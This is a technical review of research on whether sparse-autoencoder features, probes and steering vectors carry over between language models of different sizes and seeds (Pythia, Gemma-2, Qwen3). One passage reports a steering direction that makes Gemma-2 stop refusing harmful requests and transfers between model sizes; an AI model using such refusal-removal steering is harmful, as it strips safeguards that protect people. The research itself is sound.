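Both papers report the highest similarity scores in the middle layers. In Pythia, layers 2 and 3 of the 70m model were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the 160m model, and the last layer of the 70m model was most similar to later layers of the 160m model. In Gemma-2, Son and colleagues report SVCCA scores of 0.64 to 0.71 across neighbouring middle layers, about 0.35 for early layers and an average of 0.37 for layer 39 of the 9B model. RSA scores followed the same pattern, at 0.15 to 0.20 in the middle layers and less than 0.08 in the early and late layers.

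Lan and colleagues suggest that early layers have too little content to compare and late layers are too specific or complex. This fits earlier work they cite, in which the best steering vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy came from middle layers. If the same held for Qwen3, researchers could start with the middle of each model and skip most of the layer pairs.

The pattern depends on the measure, though. Son and colleagues also measured how strongly the matched features' activations correlate, and the correlations were highest in early and late layers: layer 2 with layer 2, layer 6 with layer 6, and layer 22 of the 2B model with layer 39 of the 9B. The last pair reached 0.74 after they removed punctuation features and similar ones. So the features that fire most alike are in different layers from the features with the most similar arrangement. One possible reason is that many early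 features respond to a single word. Such features can easily fire on the same word in both models without having similar positions relative to the other features.

The pattern is also coarse, because Son and colleagues tested only six of the 9B model's 42 layers. They tested none between layers 25 and 39, so they couldn't determine where in the later layers the similarity falls off. Lan and colleagues compared EleutherAI's dictionaries for different layers of Pythia-70m and found notable similarity between different middle and later layers, so a high score between two middle layers doesn't mean they do the same job.

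### Groups of related concepts

Some of the highest scores between models of different sizes come from small groups of features with a common theme. Lan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for lists of words about time, emotions, countries and so on, and removed ambiguous words by hand. A feature joined a group if one of the group's words appeared among its five strongest activations. They then matched features within each group across the two models. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, where "shuffled" means random pairing within the same group:

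| Group | Features | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Month names | 32 | not given | not given | 0.76 |

Group size has far too small an effect on SVCCA to explain a score of 0.83, even though SVCCA tends to be higher for small groups and the smallest group here has the highest score. The shuffled pairs have the same number of features, so group size raises their scores by the same amount.

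Repeated words are a bigger concern. The 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m cover only 13 words. The two most common are "pain" and "free", with four features each, and "free" barely names an emotion. Features for the same word probably lie close together in any model, which would raise the scores even if the models arranged different emotions differently. Lan and colleagues checked the word counts and concluded that no word was greatly over-represented.

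A rough calculation for RSA supports them. Suppose a share p of all feature pairs have the same word, these pairs are the closest in both models, and all other distances are unrelated. The expected Spearman correlation is then

$$\mathrm{RSA} \approx 3p(1-p)$$

In the emotion group, about 19 of the 276 possible pairs share a word. The formula predicts a score of 0.19 from those repeated words alone, but the actual score is 0.46. For the 32 month features, it predicts 0.16 if they are spread evenly over the twelve names, but the actual score is 0.76. Repeated words therefore can't easily explain either score. The month result is probably the paper's best evidence for a shared arrangement, and it fits the earlier finding that several models arrange the months in a circle. The time and calendar groups, which score about 0.10, are much weaker evidence, and the calendar group is a subset of the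 time group.

Lan and colleagues also report that every concept group scored higher than random feature sets of the same size. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because they looked for partners only within the two random sets, where most features' true partners were missing. They suggest a stricter test, comparing each group with the same number of well-correlated pairs drawn from the whole dictionary. Until someone runs it, the high group scores don't show that features about one concept are more alike across models than other well-matched features.

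Son and colleagues also tested combined concept groups. At layer 10 of both Gemma-2 models, emotion and time together scored 0.62 on SVCCA, and nature and people scored 0.63. Country and people scored only 0.03, below the shuffled average of 0.13. They suggest that the models are unlikely to group countries with people during training, whereas nature and people make sense together. This explanation is hard to accept, because text about countries often mentions people. The layers also differed between these comparisons, since the country and people score comes from layer 10 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B.

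A score below the shuffled average is odd, because if the models simply arranged these features differently, the real pairs should score about as well as shuffled ones. The reported p-value of 0.02 makes sense only if the real pairing did worse than nearly all the random ones, which suggests bad matching or a very small group. The failure is therefore weak evidence against a shared space, but it shows how unreliable scores for small groups can be.

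### Controls within one model

A score of 0.70 is easier to judge next to scores for models that should agree. Lan and colleagues ran several such comparisons:

| Comparison | SVCCA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, layers 11 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.195 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| One-layer TinyStories model, two SAE seeds | 0.94 | not given |
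| Pythia-70m, two SAE seeds, average over matching layers | 0.38 | not given |

The instruction-tuned comparison makes the low RSA scores weaker evidence against a shared feature space. Two versions of one model, with the same width and mostly the same training, scored only 0.25, so 0.195 between models of different sizes isn't far below what RSA gives in a favourable case. An SAE compared with itself scores about 1, so RSA seems to drop sharply as soon as the dictionaries differ at all, as one would expect when most features are nearly perpendicular. Lan and colleagues, however, interpret the lower RSA scores as a sign of weaker similarity in pairwise distances.

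The two seed comparisons gave very different scores, although the SAEs in each pair differed only in random seed. The pair for a one-layer model trained on simple stories scored 0.94, while the pair for Pythia-70m averaged 0.38. Lan and colleagues attribute the low score to the quality of the Pythia SAEs, which they trained on far less text than EleutherAI used for its own. That seems plausible, but the main Pythia results use EleutherAI's SAEs, and the paper has no seed comparison for SAEs of that quality, so those results lack a proper same-model baseline.

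Dictionary width made no clear difference to how well features matched. Within Pythia-70m, Lan and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 and 32,000 features, and others with 32,000 and 64,000, and only 3 to 4% of pairs remained after filtering. Across the two Pythia models, they paired 16,000 features with 24,000, and 32,000 with 49,000, keeping the ratio of features to hidden size constant. SVCCA was moderately high for some layers, and RSA was very low. These comparisons also used the weaker SAEs, and Lan and colleagues didn't check for feature splitting, so the results don't show whether wider dictionaries would match better.

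The control with a randomised Pythia-70m is more useful because Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between it and the trained model, even when they compared the same layer in both.

### How much the filters decide

The scores describe only the pairs that pass the filters. Lan and colleagues say that 10–30% pass, typically 20%. Their counts for Pythia are a bit lower. Across the 55 layer pairs, 6–23% of the 32,768 features remain, with an average of 13%. A score of 0.70 therefore means that a minority of features, selected because they looked comparable, have well-aligned directions, not that 70% of the feature space is shared.

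Some of the criteria for selecting feature pairs directly favour agreement. Lan and colleagues generally dropped pairs with a correlation below 0.1, which is a loose cutoff, but the first version of the paper also kept only pairs that shared a word among their five strongest activations. Pairs with no such word in common were therefore excluded, although they could have been evidence against the hypothesis.

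Lan and colleagues reply that they aimed to find large subspaces that match, not to pair every feature. They also argue that the punctuation filter removes bad pairings more than real differences. In the TinyStories model, removing features that fire on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. This shows that discarding just any features doesn't raise the score, but the check is limited because a random token probably accounts for far fewer features than a full stop.

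The first reply is a fair defence of the claim that some shared subspace exists, because a filtered sample is enough to show that. But the filtered scores don't measure what share of a Qwen3-1.7B dictionary reappears in Qwen3-8B. Low survival isn't evidence that two models differ, either, since only 22% of pairs survived on average when Lan and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B with its own instruction-tuned version.

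### What random pairing leaves open

With thousands of pairs, almost any relationship between the two models will beat random pairing, so the tiny p-values add little. The size of the score matters more, but it comes from SVCCA, a global similarity measure, and there is evidence that such measures can mislead. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues on whether neural networks converge on similar representations. Gröger and colleagues found that after calibration, the apparent convergence on global measures largely disappeared, while agreement about which items are close neighbours persisted. They compared data points rather than SAE features, so their result may not carry over to features, but it is a good reason to test whether matched features have the same nearest neighbours.

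The matching step looks sounder than the random baseline. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70m with several seeds and examined the features that appeared in every run. Matched features had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while a random partner with the same firing frequency had at most 0.03. Firing rates are unlikely to explain a difference that large. But they used 1.31 million tokens, over forty times as many as the main Pythia comparison between sizes, and studied only the most reliable features of one model.

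A more basic doubt is whether high SVCCA is evidence about features at all. A decoder direction roughly describes how the residual stream changes when a feature is on. If a linear map relates two models' residual streams, features that fire on the same tokens should have directions related by about the same map. The models' average activations over an arbitrary set of tokens would be related in the same way. High SVCCA is therefore good evidence that the models arrange the same text similarly, but weaker evidence that SAE features are the units they share. Repeating the analysis with arbitrary token sets would distinguish these possibilities. Comparing against the randomised model doesn't, because its residual stream wouldn't be expected to line up with the trained model's anyway.

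Lim and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70m to predict which features reappear across seeds, using six statistics such as how close a feature lies to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160m and 0.819 on Pythia-410m, almost as well as classifiers trained on those models (0.852 and 0.831). So the dictionaries are organised alike in at least this respect, though they don't necessarily contain the same concepts. The classifier also worked fairly well on GPT-2 small, a model from another family.

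### Using tools from the 2B model on the 9B model

Son and colleagues conclude that people could build and test interpretability tools on Gemma-2-2B before "deploying them unchanged on the 9 B model". Their results don't support this, and they didn't try any tool on the larger model. Most tools can't be deployed unchanged, because an SAE, probe or steering vector for the 2B model works with vectors of 2,304 numbers, and the 9B model's vectors are longer.

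An SAE trained on one model fails when applied unchanged to another, even if the two models have the same width. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, took nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds and applied the SAE from one to the activations of the others. From the second block onward, explained variance was negative at every layer, so the SAE did worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann fitted a rotation between each pair of models, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. This is expected, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary.

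Two claims in McCann's post are hard to reconcile. McCann reports that the SAEs' decoder directions matched across seeds with average best cosines above 0.9 before any rotation, but also that the models differ by what looks like a random rotation, which should reduce those cosines to about 0.2. The post also cites Lan and colleagues as a source for such high cosines, although they matched features across models by activation correlation. The reconstruction test doesn't depend on either point.

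Researchers could reuse some materials from the 2B model on the 9B model without change, such as a list of concepts to look for or a set of test sentences. They could reuse labels only for features with a reliable match, and they can't tell from the published scores which individual features have one. Lan and colleagues are more cautious about transfer than Son and colleagues. They suggest that similar feature spaces may allow researchers to transfer features, and even circuits, through a learned mapping between the models.

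## The view that features carry over through a linear map

Chen and colleagues are less concerned than Lan and colleagues with whether two separately trained dictionaries agree. They argue that if models in a family represent many of the same features as directions in similarly organised spaces, an affine map should translate those features from one residual stream to the other. After translation, a dictionary, probe or steering vector from the small model should work in the large one. Researchers can test this claim by putting a translated vector into the large model and observing the effect.

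Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a theoretical reason to expect such a map. They suppose that the active features for a given input add up to a vector u in a universal space with more dimensions than either model. Each model's activation is a linear projection of u:

$$h_S = M_S\,u + b_S, \qquad h_T = M_T\,u + b_T$$

The matrix A = M_T M_S⁺ maps the small model S to the large model T by undoing the projection M_S and then applying M_T. M_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. But M_S reduces the number of dimensions, so different vectors u can produce the same small-model activation, and no map can separate them afterwards. The derivation also assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength, which is nearly the claim in dispute.

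Bello and colleagues fit a linear map between the decoder matrices of two SAEs, one for Gemma-2-9B and one for Gemma-2-2B. The result probably isn't evidence for this picture, though they call it strong evidence because the error, about 114, is far less than they got with random matrices. The fit pairs features by index, which is arbitrary in separately trained dictionaries. If every decoder direction has length 1, the 2B matrix of 16,384 directions has a Frobenius norm of √16,384 = 128. Fitting it with 3,584 unrelated columns would explain about 22% of the variance by chance and leave an error of 128 × √0.78, or about 113. The random matrices may have given larger errors because their entries were larger. Interventions provide better evidence for a linear map.

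### Training a stitch

Chen and colleagues train two maps together, one from the small model A up to the large model B and one back down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = P_\uparrow h_A + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow$$

The loss for each token has four mean squared errors:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} ={}& \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A)\\ &+ \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B)\end{aligned}$$

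The first two terms train each map to predict the other model's activation. The last two train the maps to undo each other, and α = 1 gives them equal weight. The training data was 180,000 samples of web text, excluding special tokens. The loss doesn't use the models' next-token predictions, so those predictions provide a separate test of the stitch.

For that test, one model processes the text up to the chosen layer, the stitch translates its activations, and the other model does the rest. These are the resulting losses in nats (natural-log units), where lower is better:

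| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large, down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance, and they conclude that the weaker model limits the combination. That fits GPT-2, where going from small to medium gives almost exactly GPT-2 small's loss. It fits the other pairs less well. Going from Gemma-2-2B into 9B gives a higher loss than either model alone. The loss is 0.92 nats above the 9B model's, so the probability of the correct next token falls, as a geometric average, to about 40% of what the 9B model alone assigns.

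Still, the later layers can use the translated activations. The small-to-large Pythia stitch has a loss of 3.99, whereas guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give 10.8. The stitching result is evidence about how the models use their activations, which correlations between features cannot provide.

The small model's activations can also be mapped to the large model and back with a loss increase of less than 1% in all three pairs. This is much weaker evidence of shared features than it may seem, because almost any linear map into a wider space, even a random one, can be undone exactly, and the training loss is lower for maps that undo each other.

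### Moving a whole dictionary

With both maps in hand, Chen and colleagues can use the small model's SAE on the large model in three steps. They map the large model's activation down, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. The first step changes the input to the SAE's activation function σ:

$$f(h_B) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(P_\downarrow h_B + b_\downarrow) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The last step changes the output:

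$$\hat{h}_B = P_\uparrow\big(W_{dec}\,f(h_B) + b_{dec}\big) + b_\uparrow$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives an ordinary SAE for the large model, with these weights:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \qquad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}b_\downarrow + b_{enc}$$

$$W'_{dec} = P_\uparrow W_{dec}, \qquad b'_{dec} = P_\uparrow b_{dec} + b_\uparrow$$

If researchers moved the Qwen3-1.7B dictionary to Qwen3-8B this way, it would still have 32,768 features, but each would read and write vectors of 4,096 numbers instead of 2,048. Feature 300 in the new dictionary would come from feature 300 in the old one, so no matching step would be needed. The pairing would not be evidence that the large model has the feature, because the procedure gives every feature a partner whether or not the large model uses it.

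The moved SAEs reconstruct activations much worse than the originals did in the small models. In this table, "added loss" is the increase in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation.

| SAE | Unexplained variance, small model | Unexplained variance, large model | Added loss, small model | Added loss, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
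| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues say that these results are better than random but certainly worse than those of a fully trained SAE. The Gemma SAE added the least loss when transferred. It also kept about the same number of features active per token, 75 compared with 77 originally. This number could have changed because the Gemma SAE has a threshold for each feature, whereas the Pythia and GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, which fixes it.

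### What the small model's width leaves out

As noted earlier, a moved dictionary can use only as many dimensions as the small model has. This limits both its encoder and its decoder. Suppose the large model has three dimensions, the small model has two, and the map down drops the third coordinate. The activations (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, 0) both become (2, 1), so they activate the same features. When mapped back to the large model, those features can only add vectors that lie in one plane.

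In real models the lost directions don't line up with coordinates, but the same limit applies. Training a wider SAE on the small model wouldn't help, since its extra features would pass through the same maps.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains the poor reconstruction. In their stitching results, the limit seems to explain only a small part of it for Pythia and GPT-2. Mapping the large model's activations into the small model's space and back without an SAE imposes the same limit, but adds only 0.15 nats of loss for Pythia and 0.04 for GPT-2. Adding the loss from the SAE in the small model gives totals of 0.51 and 0.12, far below the actual increases of 2.16 and 0.96. For Gemma, the total is 0.80, close to the actual 0.85.

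Losses don't have to add up like this, but the gap for Pythia and GPT-2 suggests that their SAEs handle the mapped-down activations badly. One possible reason is that the two maps are required to undo each other, which favors a map down that puts information about the large model in directions the small model barely uses. The small model's SAE may have no features there.

The limit could still matter for rare features of the large model, which contribute little to the average loss. Bello and colleagues tried a method that can avoid it, fitting a linear map from the feature activations of a Gemma-2-2B SAE directly to the 9B model's activations. There are many more features than dimensions, and the feature activations aren't a linear function of the 2B model's residual stream, so the resulting directions can span the 9B model's whole space. They used the map to steer the 9B model with features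 for capital letters, dogs and French, and report that this worked better than mapping residual stream vectors. Three features are too few to tell how general this result is.

### Using a moved dictionary to start training

Further training also removes the rank limit, because it can change the weights in any direction. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160m from two starting points, random weights and the SAE moved from Pythia-70m. The moved SAE needed 30–50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance, including the computation used to train the stitch. Its decoder directions also changed less during training than those of the randomly initialised SAE, as expected if many features start near their final positions. Chen and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2.

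The compute saving depends on already having the small model's SAE. By their estimates, a full training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ floating-point operations for Pythia-70m and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for Pythia-160m, while the stitch takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁵. If the 30–50% saving held for a full run, someone who needed SAEs for both models would save 18–30% overall. Someone who needed only the larger model's SAE would use more compute by training the small model's first. These figures assume that the activations are already stored, and for small dictionaries the compute for the stitch can cancel the saving.

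The head start also seems to fade. Chen and colleagues fitted curves in which reconstruction error falls as a power of compute. The exponent is 0.14 for moved SAEs and 0.16 for SAEs trained from scratch on Pythia, and 0.10 and 0.15 on GPT-2, so the SAEs trained from scratch gradually catch up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are rough. Moved SAEs also ended up with more dead features, because they inherited those of the original.

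This experiment is stronger evidence that the training method is useful than that the features are shared. Random weights are a poor starting point, and the moved SAE may do better partly because its directions lie where the large model's activations vary most. A fairer comparison would start from directions with the same overall spread but no connection to the small model's features.

### Probes and languages

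A probe can transfer between models if the one direction or few features it uses carry over through the map. Chen and colleagues tested this on eight classification datasets, moving probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. A probe trained on the small model's full activations did about as well on the large model's activations, once these were mapped into the small model's space, as a probe trained on the large model itself. Without retraining, probes that used between one and fifty SAE features also beat random features on most datasets, but they did badly on datasets about programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features brought them close to probes based on the large model's own SAE, so the features still carried the relevant information but the original probe weights no longer suited them.

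Steering gave more uneven results. For each of twenty European languages, Chen and colleagues subtracted the average activation on English text from the average activation on text in that language. They used the resulting direction to steer Gemma-2 toward answering ordinary English prompts in that language, and they transferred each direction between the 2B and 9B models. The table shows the share of answers in the target language for eight of the twenty.

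| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% | 42% | 25% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

Transfer fails most clearly for Greek. Both models have a direction that makes them write Greek, but the 2B model's direction almost never works in the 9B. The cause may be the stitch rather than a difference in how the two models represent Greek. The stitch was trained mostly on English text, and Chen and colleagues found that steering transferred better for languages that were more common in that text. If Greek transferred after they retrained the stitch on multilingual text, that would show that the original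 stitch caused the failure.

The opposite happens with French, where the 9B model's own vector barely works in the 9B but works well once moved to the 2B, so it does contain a usable French direction. The 9B model may need a different steering strength, or the map to the 2B may remove an interfering part of the vector. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' summary measure divides the moved vector's success rate by the native vector's and caps the result at 1, so it counts all four languages as complete successes. Averaged over all twenty languages, the 9B model answers in the target language 32% of the time with its own vectors and 22% with moved ones.

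Steering the instruction-tuned models towards particular answer formats worked less well, and moved vectors never outperformed native ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special tokens that mark turns in a chat caused the problem, because they took the steering vectors from the last token of the prompt and the stitch wasn't trained on such tokens. As with Greek, the stitch seems least reliable on text that its training data didn't cover.

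### Features with known roles

In a broad comparison, Chen and colleagues found that features for sentence structure moved more consistently than features for meaning. They also looked at three features in GPT-2 small with recognisable roles, because a moved feature could fire in the right places without doing the same job. Two of the three are the entropy features described earlier, which are related to confidence. In GPT-2 medium, their directions still had a large norm and still lay mostly where the unembedding has little effect. These are geometric properties, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the moved features change GPT-2 medium's confidence.

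Chen and colleagues did intervene on the third, an attention-deactivation feature. An attention head, the part of a layer that copies information between tokens, often has nothing useful to copy. When this happens, it directs most of its attention to the first token in the text. This feature pushes a later head into that inactive state. When they removed the translated feature's contribution to a particular head in GPT-2 medium, the head attended less to the first token, as expected. But they had many later heads to search through, and the same feature had the opposite effect on another head, which they couldn't explain. The result shows that a feature can keep a causal role after translation, but one feature in one pair of models isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

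### Steering larger models from smaller ones

Bello and colleagues tested steering across sizes without moving a dictionary. They took a direction that makes Gemma-2-2B stop refusing harmful requests, mapped it to the 9B model, and found that it had the same effect as the 9B model's own direction. Moving a direction from the 9B to the 2B worked too. They used 15 responses at each steering strength, so the test could miss moderate differences.

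Bello and colleagues' larger test used multiple-choice questions about the model's behaviour. They measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, and the results with native and moved vectors were highly correlated. This is weak evidence, because the same model answered the same questions both times, so the scores would be highly correlated even if neither vector did anything. They should have correlated the changes in preference relative to the unsteered model. They also added the map's constant term to each steering vector, although a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the constant should cancel. Every moved vector therefore had a common component unrelated to the behaviour it was meant to control.

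Bello and colleagues also report that Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map in concurrent work, got mixed or negative results with affine maps. So whether affine maps work may depend on the models, the training text or the behaviour.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested this more carefully on Qwen3. He built a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that reduces expressions of self-doubt in the model's reasoning, and applied it at paragraph breaks to shorten solutions to maths problems. He then fitted linear maps from this model to three larger Qwen3 models and tuned the steering strength for each. The 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B models use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters for each token. The table gives the reduction in generated tokens on 400 maths questions.

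| Direction added | 8B | 30B-A3B | 235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.7B, mapped | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Random 1.7B direction, mapped | −6.6% | −7.2% | −3.5% (other questions) |
| Simple difference of averages, from 1.7B, mapped | 22.0% | 30.6% (other questions) | not run |
| Simple difference of averages, built in the larger model | 26.7% | 25.9% | not run |

The random directions are the most important control. They went through the same maps but made the answers longer, so the saving depends on the original direction. The two rows of simple differences come closest to testing the map itself. In the 8B model, the direction from the 1.7B model achieved about four fifths of the saving of a direction built from the 8B model's own activations.

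The savings are similar across sizes partly because Vitenko chose the steering strength that came closest to the 1.7B model's saving on practice questions, subject to limits on accuracy. The steering is also strong, with an added vector three quarters as long as the activation in the 8B model and one and a half times as long in the largest. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the 400 questions in all three larger models, but by 3 to 6 points on competition problems.

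Vitenko also mapped larger models' activations to the 1.7B model's space and back, which kept 58% of the variance for the 8B model and 69% for the 30B-A3B. The 30B-A3B and the 1.7B model both have a hidden size of 2,048, so the rank limit can't explain any of the 31% loss. Either the two models represent partly different information, or they represent some of the same information in ways that no linear map can relate.

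He found a hint that the lost part includes information specific to the larger model. He had trained a network to describe the 1.7B model's activations in words, and he applied it to activations mapped down from the larger models. The descriptions were mostly about the text. They correlated only weakly with whether the larger model was more likely than the small one to start doubting its reasoning (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). Tools moved from a small model may therefore work best on what the two models have in common, and be less useful for finding behaviour that appears only in the larger one.

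Vitenko's experiment is the most direct evidence on Qwen3, but it tested one direction for one behaviour and didn't use an SAE. It shows that a direction can keep its effect across a large range of model sizes, not that most features do.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes a stronger claim about models of the same size. He argues that models with the same architecture but different random seeds compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the features would be arranged identically in each model. As described earlier, the best-fitting rotation between two Pythia-70m models let one model's SAE reconstruct the other's activations.

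Much of the evidence concerns how random the rotation looks. The distance between a rotation matrix R and the identity matrix I, which changes nothing, is

$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F = \sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)}$$

The trace of a random rotation, tr(R), is close to zero, so with d = 512 the distance should be about √1,024 = 32. McCann's average was 31.99, and the matrices' eigenvalues also looked like those of random rotations. This is good evidence that the models' axes are unrelated, as expected. But the fitting method returns a rotation or reflection for any two sets of activations, so the result doesn't show that the models differ only by a rotation.

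The reconstruction scores are also limited evidence, because a high score doesn't require the features to match. In a tiny model trained to check brackets, explained variance after rotation was 0.98–0.99, but the same SAE scored 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the model's activations. Activation correlation is a better test. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation between a feature's activations on the two models rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 afterward. Rotation therefore partly aligns the models, but these correlations are too low to support McCann's view that it leaves only a small difference.

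The strangest result is still the high decoder cosines before any rotation. McCann concludes from them that the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated axes. But an SAE's encoder and decoder use the same coordinates. If one model's activations are h and the other's are Rh, an equally good SAE for the second model has the weights

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}R^{\top}, \qquad W'_{dec} = R\,W_{dec}$$

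Both sets of directions rotate, so a random rotation should lower even the best cosines to about 0.2. Cosines above 0.9 are incompatible with a random rotation, unless they come from the SAE training.

The SAEs may have started from the same random directions and barely moved. McCann trained them on only 65,536 tokens, compared with billions for Chen and colleagues' SAEs, and he doesn't say how he initialised them. Retraining with a different starting point for each SAE would test this. If the cosines then fell below 0.2, the original cosines were not evidence about the models. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to look hardest at the claim that the rotations are random, but the cosines seem to need checking more.

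The steering results are also incomplete. McCann found that unrotated steering vectors changed the output of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's output, which he describes as an inverted effect. But he measured only the size of the change in the output probabilities, not its direction, so the vectors may just have disrupted the models. He recommends rotating the vectors first but reports no test of this, and the forum post lists the success of rotated vectors as a prediction.

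Even if the rotation claim is right for seeds, it doesn't settle the question for sizes, because no rotation can relate models of different widths. The nearest equivalent would be a map that places the small model's space inside the large one's while preserving lengths and angles. Chen and colleagues' stitches can also stretch and shrink directions, so their success doesn't show that models of different sizes have the same arrangement of features.

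## The view that the dictionaries are too unstable to compare feature by feature

A claim that a particular feature of Qwen3-1.7B is present in or missing from Qwen3-8B usually relies on comparing the two models' SAE dictionaries. Sceptics point out that two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different features. If so, finding a feature only in the larger model's dictionary doesn't show that the models differ, because two dictionaries for a single model can differ in the same way. A steering vector moved between models through a linear map can still work even if their dictionaries don't match.

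### Two dictionaries for one model

The main evidence comes from Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2026). They trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The SAEs in their main pair each had 32,768 features and were trained on 8 billion tokens to reconstruct the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160m, not the residual stream.

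Paulo and Belrose paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. By this test, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for a block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Taking each feature's nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same result, so the matching rule doesn't explain these low figures.

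As more SAEs were trained on the same Pythia block, the share of features in one dictionary with no counterpart in any of the others fell slowly, from 58% with two dictionaries to about 35% with nine.

Some of the unmatched features are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell which texts activated it about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who found a feature like this only in Qwen3-8B might be too quick to conclude that the larger model had learned something new about legal writing.

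Overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose made the dictionaries wider or allowed more active features, though longer training raised it. This complicates comparisons between model sizes because larger models usually get wider dictionaries, as in *Qwen-Scope*. A larger model's dictionary could therefore be harder to reproduce even if its features were equally well defined.

Shared starting weights can cause the opposite error, making dictionaries seem to agree more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection for Gemma-2, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains earlier reports of good matches between neighbouring layers. It could also inflate agreement between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which have the same width. SAEs for models of different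 widths can't start with the same directions, so the problem should be smaller there. But Gemma Scope can't show how much two dictionaries for the same Gemma model would differ if they started from different seeds.

### Whether a correct dictionary exists

More training or better matching would solve the problem only if there were one right set of features to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set canonical and defines it as unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken down into simpler ones). Paulo and Belrose's results count against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two by varying dictionary width.

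A test of completeness extended Bussmann and Leask's earlier work on combining dictionaries for GPT-2 small. It moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288. Each step first added features from the larger dictionary that had no close match in the smaller one, then replaced groups of similar features with their counterparts from the larger one. Both kinds of change reduced the average reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionaries had left out information about the same model.

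To show how features may fail to be atomic, Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary with six features could describe a blue square using two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, could describe it using only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it can favour "blue square" even though the model represents colour and shape separately.

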